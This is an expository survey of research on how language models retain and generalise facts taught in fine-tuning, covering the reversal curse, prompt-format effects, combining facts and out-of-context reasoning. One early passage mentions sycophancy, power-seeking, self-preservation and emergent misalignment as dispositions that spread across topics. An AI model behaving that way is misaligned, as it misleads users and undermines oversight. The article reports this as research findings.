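# Facts learned in fine-tuning: how closely they stay tied to their training form, and when models infer beyond it

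## What it means for a fact to be tied to its training form

Large language models learn facts by training on text, but they can often reproduce a new fact only in the wording, word order, question format or task in which they learned it. Such a fact is tied to its training form. Researchers usually test for this by training a model on a statement it cannot have seen before, then asking about the same fact in a different way. However, models can also infer facts that no training text states.

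### How a model takes in a sentence

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training repeats this over a great many documents and nudges the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that fix its behaviour) so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. For a text of tokens t₁ … tₙ, training lowers the quantity

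loss = − Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

so each token counts only as something to predict from what stands before it. Take the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Training on it raises the probability of the title after the words "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of". No term in the sum starts from the title and predicts the composer's name.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest training run, on general text such as web pages, papers and code. Fine-tuning is a later, smaller run that adds something specific, such as a skill, a manner of answering or a handful of facts. Experiments on new facts mostly use fine-tuning because a new pretraining run costs far more. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) give this reason in *The Reversal Curse*, the source of the Hawthorne example. They also list the choice as a limitation, because real models learn most of their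 facts in pretraining.

In-context learning supplies information in the prompt without changing the model's weights, which lets researchers distinguish two kinds of failure. If a model cannot use a fact even when the sentence is in the prompt, it does not understand the relation. If it can use the sentence in the prompt but fails after training on the same sentence, the problem is how training stored the fact. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the second conclusion about the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer questions that give B and ask for A. In tests by Berglund and colleagues, GPT-3 models reversed statements in the prompt almost without error, though with the help of three worked examples.

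### Facts and dispositions

Here, a fact is a specific association between a subject and something said of it, such as Hawthorne's authorship of *Abyssal Melodies*. That fact matters only to prompts that touch on Hawthorne or his music. A disposition is a tendency that shows across many unrelated prompts. For example, sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, can affect an answer about tax as easily as one about poetry. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, call such stable tendencies "propensities" and also give power-seeking and self-preservation as examples.

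The standard example of a disposition that spreads is emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning a model on narrow flawed data, such as code with security holes, leads to harmful behaviour across many unrelated topics (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*). Hunter and colleagues mention this spread alongside the failure of facts to transfer, and take both as signs that researchers are bad at predicting how models generalise.

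The two categories overlap. "This chatbot always answers in German" is a fact about a chatbot, but a model that acts on it has something close to a disposition.

### A ladder of tests

Researchers have tested learned facts in many ways. The table arranges these tests by how much they differ from the training text, which here is the Hawthorne sentence. The reversed question comes from *The Reversal Curse*, and the other prompts are illustrations.

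| Test | Sample prompt | A right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of …" | *Abyssal Melodies* |
| Reworded sentence | "Concert-goers remember Uriah Hawthorne as the man who wrote …" | *Abyssal Melodies* |
| New question format | "Which work did Uriah Hawthorne compose?" | *Abyssal Melodies* |
| Reversed direction | "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" | Uriah Hawthorne |
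| Combination with another fact | "How long is the work that Uriah Hawthorne composed?" (a separate training document gives the length of *Abyssal Melodies* as four hours) | Four hours |
| Use in conduct, unasked | "Draft a programme for an evening of Uriah Hawthorne's music." | A programme that includes *Abyssal Melodies* |

The first test detects only copying. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, call this verbatim memorisation and measure it by splitting a training text in two, prompting with the first part and checking whether the model produces the second exactly. They reserve "factual memorisation" for cases where the model retains the content in quite different words. Copying is still worth checking, because a model that never learned the sentence will fail every harder test for that reason alone. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear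 Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, trained every model until it got all of its training items right before they tested new ones. Work on dispositions needs the same check, and Hunter and colleagues dropped 24 of 240 runs in which training had barely changed the target trait.

Changing only the format of a fact, from a sentence to a question, can lead a model to look for it partly in the wrong place. *Writability and the Pathway* (2026) reports a test on a model with an addressed memory, a store that the model consults by looking up locations. Training wrote fifty made-up facts into this memory as sentences. The researchers then prompted the model with those sentences and with a natural question about each fact, a form that never appeared in training. At the end of every sentence prompt, the model looked up only locations that training had written, but at the end of every question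 prompt, it looked up at least one that training had not. This design is unusual, and ordinary models have no such list of locations to check.

With reversal, the tests start to require logic as well as language. Mehri and Schütze distinguish paraphrase, which restates a fact in other words, from entailment, where a new fact follows necessarily from known ones. They count reversals and chains of facts as entailment. They also describe a looser kind of inference, statistical generalisation. For example, someone who reads that Mary grew up in France, went to French schools and writes in French will assume that French is her native language, though it need not be.

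Questions that combine facts (multi-hop questions) can require a model to recall one of those facts in reverse. Suppose the second document had given Hawthorne's birthplace, and the question were "Where was the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* born?" The model would have to get from the title to the composer before it could use the birthplace, so a failure might be another case of the reversal curse. The question in the table avoids this because it goes from Hawthorne to the work to its length, with each step in the trained direction. Anyone interpreting a poor multi-hop score should check the direction of each link.

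*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gives the classic example of the last test. Its fine-tuning documents stated that a company named Latent AI makes the Pangolin chatbot and that Pangolin answers in German. The model was then asked how Latent AI's system would reply to a question about the weather. Neither Pangolin nor German appears in that prompt, and the correct response is simply a reply in German.

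The tests are ordered for convenience, and nobody has shown that difficulty rises evenly from one to the next. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, use a different set: recall, paraphrase, application, composition, and counterfactual questions that contrast the new fact with ordinary knowledge. One of their facts concerns zorvathine, a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The application question is how to make solid zorvathine liquid, which a model can answer only by using the fact to give advice. Their set has no reversal test, so high scores on it and on *The Reversal Curse* mean different things.

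### How researchers score an answer

The simplest measure is exact match, in which the model generates its most probable answer and the answer counts if it contains precisely the expected words. *The Reversal Curse* used this test on ten held-out prompts per fact. An answer can fail exact match for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. A long description, for example, is harder to match than a name because it has many acceptable wordings. The question prompts in *Writability and the Pathway* did not force a short reply, so a miss there might be due to formatting.

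Some researchers therefore use another language model as the grader. O'Neill and colleagues grade each answer twice. Under strict grading, an answer passes only if it gives the conclusion the question asked for. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that states the relevant fact without answering the question. For example, if a model is asked whether a zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen and replies with only the melting rule, it passes the lenient grading and fails the strict one. The difference between the two scores measures how often a model can state a fact but cannot use it.

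Likelihood is more sensitive than either, because it can show a trace of learning in a model that never produces the right words. The researchers give the model the description and compare

log P(correct name | description) with log P(random name | description),

where the random name comes from the same fine-tuning set. If the correct name has no advantage, training has left no detectable link in that direction, which is a stronger finding than a string of wrong answers. O'Neill and colleagues show how far the two measures can part. They taught a model twenty facts one after another by repeated statements, and afterwards found 54 cases in which the model failed every held-out question about an earlier fact. In the median case, 69% of the original gain in the probability of the fact's own sentence was still there. The surviving trace was of a declarative statement of the fact, so it is no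 evidence that the model could do anything else with it.

These numbers need a baseline. Guessing at random from a set of thirty names gives 3.3%. Testing the model before fine-tuning shows how well it can guess without the fact, and putting the fact in that model's prompt shows roughly how well a model could do. For O'Neill and colleagues, these scores were 4% and 91% under lenient grading. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a study of facts inferred from scattered clues, uses a stricter baseline because models that haven't been fine-tuned often refuse to answer, which makes them look less capable than they are. It measures how often the fine-tuned model gives the correct answer for one item when asked about another. A model that had only learned to favor plausible answers would give that answer equally often whichever item it was asked about, so it would not beat the baseline.

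Dispositions are scored differently from facts. Hunter and colleagues had a model rate each response from 0 to 100 against a description of the trait, over at least a hundred test questions per trait, and compared the average with the one before training. A disposition counts as having spread if that average moves, while a fact scored by exact match counts only if the model produces one particular string. Some of the apparent contrast between facts that stay tied to their training form and dispositions that spread could therefore come from the scoring alone, and likelihood scores for facts are fairer to compare with trait scores.

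### Why the facts are invented

A well-known fact may have appeared in pretraining many times, in many wordings and in both directions. If a model fine-tuned on a sentence about Valentina Tereshkova can name the first woman in space, we can't tell whether it reversed that sentence or recalled the answer from pretraining. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that it is also hard to count how often a fact occurs in a pretraining collection. Facts about an invented composer avoid these problems because the fine-tuning documents are their only source.

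Invented facts still need checking, because a model may be able to guess the answers to questions about them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated fictional events, wrote them up in formats such as news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries, and asked a strong model every question both with and without the document. Their multiple-choice tests used only questions that the model could not answer without it. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that the untrained model scored at chance on made-up syllogisms, and interprets this as a sign that the material had not leaked into pretraining.

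Testing models on invented facts has drawbacks. *The Reversal Curse* notes that models may generalise differently about synthetic facts than about real ones. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* found that in-context learning had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning when the facts to reverse were made of nonsense words, and its authors suspect that the words themselves interfered. Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw signs that their models had partly learned what the fictional data tends to look like, apart from any single fact in it. This is a good reason to draw the random name from the same invented set, as *The Reversal Curse* does.

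### Inference from training alone

The Pangolin test requires more than recall, and *Taken out of context* distinguishes it from two easier ways of getting a German reply. The prompt could contain an instruction to answer in German, which is in-context learning. Or the fine-tuning data could contain the same question with its German answer, which the model could repeat. In the Pangolin test, the model must connect two training documents with a prompt that shares no key word with the statement about German. This is out-of-context inference, which means reaching a conclusion from premises that appeared in training but not in the prompt. Researchers usually call it out-of-context reasoning.

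In the primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026), one of the researchers who developed the idea, describes two times when the inference may happen. The first is when the model answers. If a model is asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, is told to reply immediately, and answers Camilo José Cela, it has presumably combined two facts while answering. The second is during training, when part of the inference may happen as the model finds a compact way to account for many examples. Evans grants that researchers often cannot be sure whether an answer comes from inference or memory, so they choose questions whose answers the model is unlikely to have memorized.

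*Connecting the Dots* formalizes the second case. Let z be a latent fact, one that no training example states but that many examples jointly imply. One process generates training documents that depend on z, and another generates test questions that also depend on z but look quite different. The model sees the documents only in training, and it can do well on the questions only if it has worked out z. Since it has no sentence to copy, it can't start on the lowest step of the ladder and has to start near the top.

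A model that has learned through fine-tuning that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* may be unable to name the composer when a question gives the title. Yet a model fine-tuned only on documents giving distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337" can identify the city as Paris. These findings are hard to reconcile, and they often come from models of the same family.

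## Fine-tuning on invented facts: the reversal curse

The clearest evidence that a fact can stay tied to its training form comes from testing whether a model can recall it in reverse. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on sentences pairing invented celebrities' names with descriptions. The largest version answered as many as 96.7% of new prompts correctly when the name and description came in the same order as in training, but almost none when the order was reversed. Other researchers have since reused the data, repeated the result on newer models and disputed what it means.

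### The celebrity experiment

GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, wrote the names and descriptions. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), who reused the data in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, describe the pairing as random, so a name gives no clue to its description. The ninety facts fall into three sets of thirty. In the name-first set, every sentence puts the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In the description-first set, the order is reversed, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The other thirty facts appear in both orders, in separate documents.

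Each fact has thirty wordings, and in the two one-way sets all thirty put the name and description in the same order. Every document is one short sentence about one person. Ordinary prose, by contrast, often states a fact in both orders. An article that calls Valentina Tereshkova the first woman in space may begin its next sentence with "As the first woman in space, Tereshkova", so a model trained on the article is trained on both orders.

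A reversal test is fair only if the reversed statement follows from the original. "Hawthorne is a composer" does not make Hawthorne the right answer to "Name a composer". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) requires a valid reversal to use the proper inverse of the relation, which swapping the two names around "is" may not produce. Berglund and colleagues intended each of their descriptions to fit only one person, which meets this condition.

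After training, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 96.7% on the description-first facts in the trained direction and 50.0% on the name-first ones. The researchers attributed part of that difference to exact-match scoring, which penalises long descriptions. In the reverse direction, the model scored 0.1% and 0.0%. With thirty facts, ten prompts and three training runs, 0.1% is about one right answer in nine hundred. The wrong answers can sound confident. When Lin and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 2, a model from Meta, it named the director of *A Journey Through Time* as "none other than" Cora Bellingham, another of the invented celebrities.

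The likelihood test gives clearer evidence. The researchers did three training runs at each of four model sizes, and statistical tests found no difference between the log-probability of the correct name and that of a random one in any of the twelve runs. In one run of the largest model, the averages were −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random one. Thirty pairs per run is a small sample and could hide a weak advantage for the correct name, but the random name was slightly more probable in eleven of the twelve runs.

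Berglund and colleagues ran the likelihood test only on name-first facts. Their evidence of failure on description-first facts is weaker, because it shows only that the model did not reproduce a long description word for word.

### Attempts to rescue the reverse direction

A badly run experiment can also produce a score of zero, so the team looked for any setting in which the reversal would appear. They tried twenty combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest GPT-3 and twelve on Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-1, but accuracy in reverse stayed near zero. They also tried prompt tuning on Llama-1, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a few vectors placed before the prompt. After this training on one name-first fact in thirty wordings, the model was no more likely to produce the name when given the right description than when given a description of somebody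 else.

Larger models can often do what smaller ones of the same design cannot, but the correct name gained no detectable advantage at any of the four GPT-3 sizes tested, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Evans, who co-wrote the paper, said in the talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs* that there were no "signs of life at all" over that range. This is a reason to doubt that a larger model of the same kind would succeed, but it is weaker evidence about models with different training, since all four sizes belong to one family.

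The reverse link might form slowly, in which case more data could help. To test this, the team trained the smallest GPT-3 on a larger dataset of about 40,000 documents, with 100 facts in each set and 100 wordings of each fact. The model scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. This was a single run on the weakest model, so it is less convincing than the comparison of model sizes.

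The training data included paraphrases because rewording had worked before, in the Pangolin experiment. By Evans's account, the model in that experiment failed completely until the researchers added some 300 rewordings of each statement, including "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", which puts the language before the chatbot's name. The thirty wordings of each one-way celebrity fact all keep the same order, and they did not improve the model's answers in the reverse direction. Evans thinks a model does not really take in a fact unless training presents it in more than one order.

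A model that learns to predict what people write has little reason to expect a reversed sentence if its training data never states facts in reverse. Half of the 3,600 training documents were therefore about celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn the pattern and extend it to the rest. It did not extend the pattern, but the training data gave it mixed evidence, because sixty of the ninety celebrities appeared in only one order.

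In a separate experiment, the "facts" were instructions for answering a question. One training set put the question first, as in "Answer 'What was your favorite book as a child?' with 'Charlotte's Web'". The other put the answer first, as in "Answer with 'Charlotte's Web' when you see 'What was your favorite book as a child?'" Each set had 1,100 question-answer pairs. For 1,000 of these, the training data also contained the plain question followed by its answer, which showed the model how such an instruction turns into a reply. The researchers then asked the model the remaining 100 questions.

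Llama-1 models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters all scored above 80% after fine-tuning on question-first instructions and below 7% after fine-tuning on answer-first ones. The answer-first scores probably reflect luck, since they kept fluctuating between 0 and 7% over twenty passes through the data, and a model can beat pure guessing by choosing a trained answer that happens to suit the question.

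This result is harder to explain away than the celebrity one, because the answer-first models saw a thousand pairs in both orders, against thirty in the celebrity data, and still did not apply the pattern to the other hundred. The question-first models followed written instructions on questions they had never seen answered. For both sets of models, word order restricted the use of a fact far more than the change from instruction to reply did.

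### What a score of zero can establish

These experiments show that a model trained on an arbitrary pairing in one order does not automatically learn to produce it in the other. A model asked to name the composer of a real symphony can use period, country or style to rule out candidates, and may answer correctly without ever having seen the fact in the question's word order. The invented *Abyssal Melodies* has no such clues. Invented facts are therefore a strict test of whether a model remembers a link, but a poor guide to how often it will fail on real questions.

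Berglund and colleagues do not make the much stronger claim that the model holds no trace of the reversed fact. They point out that nobody can test directly whether a model has deduced "B is A", because a model learns to predict human text and could have drawn the inference without writing the sentence. They also concede that the reversal may work in some setting their experiments missed.

For this reason, they describe the curse as a failure of meta-learning, meaning that the model has not learned how to learn from text of this kind. People vary the order of their sentences, so a collection of ordinary writing that contains "A is B" is more likely than chance to contain "B is A". A model that had learned this pattern would give the reversed sentence a higher probability after training on the original. GPT-3 showed no such increase on the team's prompts.

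The qualification about prompts matters because the likelihood test measures only the probability of the name immediately after the description. It would not detect a link that shows up only with other prompts.

### When the name is in the question

Lin and colleagues looked for such prompts. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral families, on the two one-way celebrity sets. They then tested each fact with an open question, where the model had to produce the answer itself, and a multiple-choice question. The four options came from the same set, so the model could not succeed just by spotting the one name it had seen in training.

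Their training differed slightly from the original in that they left out the facts stated in both orders and computed the loss over every word of each document. Lin and colleagues present the second choice as a departure from Berglund and colleagues, but Berglund and colleagues report that their GPT-3 sweep also included prompts in the loss.

The table shows the range of scores across the six models. For open questions, the score is the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's reply, so a wrong reply can earn a few points for common words.

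| Order in training | What the question gives | Open question | Multiple choice (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Description | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Description | 85–94% | 22–31% |
| Description first | Name | 5–11% | 24–28% |

Every model showed the reversal curse on open-ended questions. On multiple-choice questions, the results depended on whether the training sentences put the name or the description first. After name-first training, the models chose correctly about 70% of the time in both directions, including the one in which they answered almost no open-ended questions correctly. After description-first training, they did no better than chance in either direction, even on questions they answered almost perfectly without options.

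Lin and colleagues conclude that models understand that A and B are equivalent, at least for name-first facts, and that the curse is a weakness in backward recall. Their scores also fit a more modest explanation. When a question asks who directed *A Journey Through Time* and lists four names, the model can go from each name to its description, which is the trained direction, and choose the name whose description matches, without needing a link from the work to Barrington.

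Their follow-up experiment supports the modest account. They told four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. When the question gave a description and only the options contained names, the models trained on name-first facts still wrote a sentence with a name as its subject in 82–97% of cases. Models trained on description-first facts had the same habit, and it led them to wrong answers. One Llama 2 model could name Hawthorne as the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* when asked an open question, but when given four options, it wrote that the composer was Xavier Pendleton and chose him. Lin and colleagues call this habit of starting from names a "thinking bias".

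The models fail at multiple choice on facts taught in description-first sentences, even though these sentences put the name and description together as often as name-first sentences do. This counts against the objection, which Lin and colleagues raise themselves, that the models succeed on name-first facts merely by picking the name that appeared most often near the description.

The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave similar results. The pattern also held for invented novels and their plots instead of celebrities, where only training on title-first sentences led to success in multiple choice. The gap remained when the researchers made the names as long as the descriptions, so the length of the names does not explain it. Training on description-first facts for 20 passes instead of 3 still left multiple-choice scores near chance.

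A model's answer to an open question cannot separate what training stored from what that prompt can retrieve. For name-first facts, the models evidently stored a link from name to description, and they can use it to answer a reversed question if the prompt contains the name. A model with the reversal curse can therefore answer some reversed questions. The multiple-choice scores do not require a stored link from description to name, and the likelihood test, which had no name in the prompt, found no such link.

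With the description-first facts, the models could produce the names when asked but could not pick them from a list, a limitation that Berglund and colleagues did not test for. So even when a question runs in the trained direction, a model may be able to use a fact in one question format but not in another.

### Newer models

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) replicated the basic failure in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on forward facts alone, and its success rate on reversed questions was near zero. Their main interest is a change to the training data that raises the rate to 50%. The model is far smaller than GPT-3-175B, so the replication provides little evidence about the effect of scale.

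In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) treat the curse as a basic limitation of transformers, the design behind most large language models. They present an alternative design as the first to break the curse without using specially augmented data or letting the model see later words while it predicts earlier ones. This claim implies that ordinary transformers still fail under those conditions.

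Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods that hide some of the words in a text and make the model fill them in. On four reversal benchmarks, these methods produced correct reversed answers only when training made the model predict the entity from which the fact starts. Measurements of the models' internal states were consistent with separate entries for the two directions. If so, a model can pass a reversal test because it has learned two facts where a person would have learned one. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), which covers models trained from scratch, attributes reversal failures mainly to the order in which models process text, and less to a poor grasp of inverse relations. The two findings are compatible, since a model could understand inverse relations and still have no entry for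 the reversed fact.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen released models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, without fine-tuning. They first checked that a model could supply the fact when given the passage that leads up to it. Then they asked direct questions, which name the entity the article mentions first, and reverse questions, which name the later entity and ask for the first. All the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question was direct and 74% when it was reversed.

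In multiple choice, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine of the models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models know the link in both directions but fail to recall it. This inference faces the same objection as it did with the celebrity data, because a forward link can be enough when the model sees the options. They also found that GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions shrank from 9 points to 2 when it could reason before answering. The model may be generating candidate answers and checking each one in the forward direction, as it could with listed options. Calderon and colleagues instead suggest that reasoning helps the model find a fact it has already stored.

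The 9-point gap is much smaller than the gap after fine-tuning on one-way facts, where models almost always fail in reverse. Much of the difference may arise because pretraining presented many of the Wikipedia facts in both orders. A "reverse" question in the Wikipedia test reverses the order used in the article, but the model may have trained on other pages that state the fact in the question's order. Outside researchers cannot check this for GPT-5 because they have no access to its training data. The same problem limits what Berglund and colleagues could conclude from testing GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents.

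## Fine-tuning on invented facts: rewording, new formats and combined facts

Reversal is only one of the changes that can cause errors in a fine-tuned model. A small model may be unable to recall a fact when the prompt ends in a colon instead of "is", and larger models that recall two new facts perfectly can fail to combine them. Fine-tuning can also cause the opposite problem, where a word from a new fact appears in unrelated answers.

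### A colon instead of "is"

A model may recall a new fact in one format but not another because training stored the fact weakly, or because the model never learned to answer that kind of prompt. To separate these explanations, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model. In the first stage, one copy was trained on a thousand invented country–capital pairs written only as statements ("The capital of A is B"). The other was trained on the same pairs as statements and in four more forms, including a question with its answer and "Capital of A: B". In the second stage, both copies had identical training on a thousand new pairs, all written as statements. Any difference in recall of the new pairs must therefore come from the first stage.

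The table shows how often each copy produced exactly the right capital for 300 of the new pairs, averaged over eight repetitions. Only the first prompt appeared in training.

| Prompt | Copy trained on statements only | Copy trained on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "I know that the capital of X is" | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 89.5% | 80.1% |
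| "The capital city of X is" | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "X capital:" | 0.0% | 22.7% |

Both copies learned the new pairs equally well in the trained wording, so weak storage does not explain the gap. The statement-only copy's accuracy depended on how the prompt ended. Across sixteen prompt forms, accuracy was 2% when the prompt ended with only the last word before the answer in the training sentence, 42% with the last two words, 59% with the last three and 97% with the last four. Accuracy on the list prompt ("- Capital of X:") remained zero even with four times as much second-stage training.

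The extra forms helped even when the facts that came with them were about something else or were wrong. Earlier training on currencies raised average accuracy on the list prompt and "The capital of X:" from 1.2% to 94.4%, and training on capitals matched to the wrong countries raised it to 68.1%. Reworded statements helped far less. At an exposure of 5%, other request forms brought accuracy on the list prompt to 38.1%, compared with 0.3% for paraphrases. Adding paraphrases to the training data may therefore do little for a question asked in a form that none of them use.

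Pythia-410M is very small by current standards and has not been trained as a chat assistant. Jang and colleagues found the same contrast in other model families, but none of those models had more than 1.5 billion parameters. Chat models have already been trained on many questions with answers, which may be why the models that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on celebrity statements could answer open questions almost perfectly in the trained direction.

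### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Changing the format leaves the content of a fact alone. To see how well models draw conclusions from new facts, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* compares two ways of giving the same material to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model. The researchers either fine-tuned the model on the documents or left its weights alone and put the documents in the prompt. For the largest datasets they put in only an eighth of the documents, because long prompts caused interference. They scored both versions by computing the likelihood of each candidate answer, without showing the candidates to the model. There were four datasets:

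- A hundred comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each in ten documents. The model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp".
- Sixty-nine syllogisms, each with both premises in one document: "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." From six possible statements about troff and yomp, the model had to pick "All troff are yomp".
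- The invented celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*, with three wrong names as alternatives.
- A hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects. The properties and relations came from the real world, but nonsense words replaced the nouns, adjectives and verbs. The researchers wrote this up as 2,200 short articles in a style like Wikipedia's.

With the celebrity sentences in the prompt, the model almost always chose the right name for a description. After fine-tuning, it almost never did, although guessing among the four names would be right 25% of the time. The fine-tuned model always preferred names it had been trained to predict, whatever the description, and these did not include the names in the name-first sentences. Lin and colleagues got scores of about 70% from models with similar training, but their questions listed the four names, so the models could work forwards from each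 name.

The researchers gave the celebrities nonsense names to test whether nonsense words explained the prompt's smaller advantage on the comparisons. Accuracy from the prompt fell considerably.

Fine-tuning did better than chance on the syllogisms, though putting the facts in the prompt worked much better. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning beat chance through word association. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may favour "All X include Z" because the words fit, and this shortcut gives the wrong answer for most kinds of syllogism.

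In the hierarchy, putting the documents in the prompt worked moderately better than fine-tuning, even on reworded versions of the training statements. It barely helped with one set of categories, for which the documents stated only the larger category each belonged to, so the model had to infer everything else.

Surprisingly, fine-tuning alone enabled the model to answer some reversed questions about the hierarchy. For example, the documents might say that birds include eagles, and the test might ask what eagles are a type of. If the documents say elsewhere that eagles have wings, a model that associates wings with birds can infer that eagles are birds without reversing "birds include eagles". The celebrities have no such related facts, since each has only one description. Real facts are usually connected to many others, which may be another reason why GPT-5 lost only nine points on reversed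 questions about Wikipedia.

### Adding the inferences to the training data

Since the model could draw these conclusions from a prompt, the researchers used it to write them down and added them to the training data. In one method, they gave a language model a single sentence and asked for rewordings and reversals. In another, they put the whole training set in the prompt and asked for every consequence of one document, including those that depended on other documents. After fine-tuning on the enlarged data, the model reversed the celebrity facts about as well as it did when they were in the prompt. This training worked better than ordinary fine-tuning throughout, and often better than prompting on the hierarchy.

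Training worked better when each sentence was a separate training example. The researchers suggest that if a document states a fact twice, the first statement makes the second easy to predict, so the model learns little from the second.

Adding a model's inferences to its fine-tuning data may help only because the added text contains the test answers. If the model reverses "A is B" by writing "B is A", fine-tuning on that sentence turns a test of inference into a test of recall. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), two of whom had worked on the earlier study, checked for this with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. They fine-tuned it on two hierarchies but added inferences to only one. On the other hierarchy, the added inferences gave no measurable gain over ordinary fine-tuning. They think the gain on the first hierarchy's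 hardest reversals came from copies of the test questions in the added text.

Training a model on some facts in reversed form does not seem to help it with the rest, as Berglund and colleagues also found. In the capitals experiment, by contrast, training on a format with some facts helped with others.

Chaudhry and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned model to reason in writing. They used a stronger model's examples of how to recall relevant facts, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The model could also apply this skill to the hierarchy on which it had not practised this reasoning. On syllogisms from the first hierarchy, it did about as well as it did when given the entire training set in its prompt.

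On reversed questions, reasoning helped a great deal when the model could work out the answer from other facts. When the answer depended on reversing the trained statement alone, reasoning still improved the model's score, but it stayed well below the score with the documents in the prompt. Even with reasoning, the model could not recall the statement in reverse, so it proposed candidate answers and checked them unreliably. This makes it more likely that GPT-5 also narrowed its gap on reversed questions by guessing and checking, although the two models had very different training.

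### Combining two new facts

To test whether a model combines facts internally, researchers ask for the answer alone, because a model that writes out its reasoning can split a question about two facts into two simple questions. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 trios of names, such as Russ, Hay and Showing, where Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in the city of Showing. They fine-tuned four models, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to GPT-4o, on questions and answers about each fact in thirty wordings, with the two facts in separate documents.

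For 450 of the trios, training also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with and without written steps, so the models could learn what such a question requires. The test used the combined questions for the other 243 trios. Each question followed the facts in the direction they were trained, from Russ to Hay to Showing, so the reversal curse could not cause a failure.

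The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the combined questions when they could write down the intermediate name. When they had to answer directly, they scored at chance. In the two models whose likelihoods Balesni and colleagues could measure, the correct city was no more probable throughout training than a city taken from another question.

One possible cause was where the network stored the facts. A transformer processes a prompt through a series of layers, so it can look up Hay's birthplace only after an earlier layer has produced Hay. If training stores the birthplace in an earlier layer than the marriage, the model produces Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But random storage would put about half the pairs in the right order, so this cause alone predicts a score near 50%. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order in Llama 3 by training the first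 fact into earlier layers and the second into later ones, but direct answers stayed at chance. An extra training signal that rewarded the model for forming the middle name internally did not help either.

Direct answers rose above chance when both facts were in the same training document or when both were in the prompt among ten unrelated trios. The first result is weak evidence that the model combined the facts. If a document mentions Russ, then Hay, then Showing, training raises the probability of Showing when Russ is already in the context, so the model can learn to go from Russ to Showing directly. The syllogisms given to Gemini 1.5 Flash also had both premises in one document, so the same effect may partly explain its above-chance score after fine-tuning.

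The strongest positive result came from combining an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 sentences like "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and then asked for facts about her favourite language, such as its creator. Because the person was invented, no pretraining text could contain the answer. The model was right about 20% of the time across seventeen such datasets. It already knew only about 65% of the real facts, so 20% is nearly a third of the highest score it could have reached. This is far from reliable, but it shows that a model can combine two separately learned facts without writing out intermediate steps.

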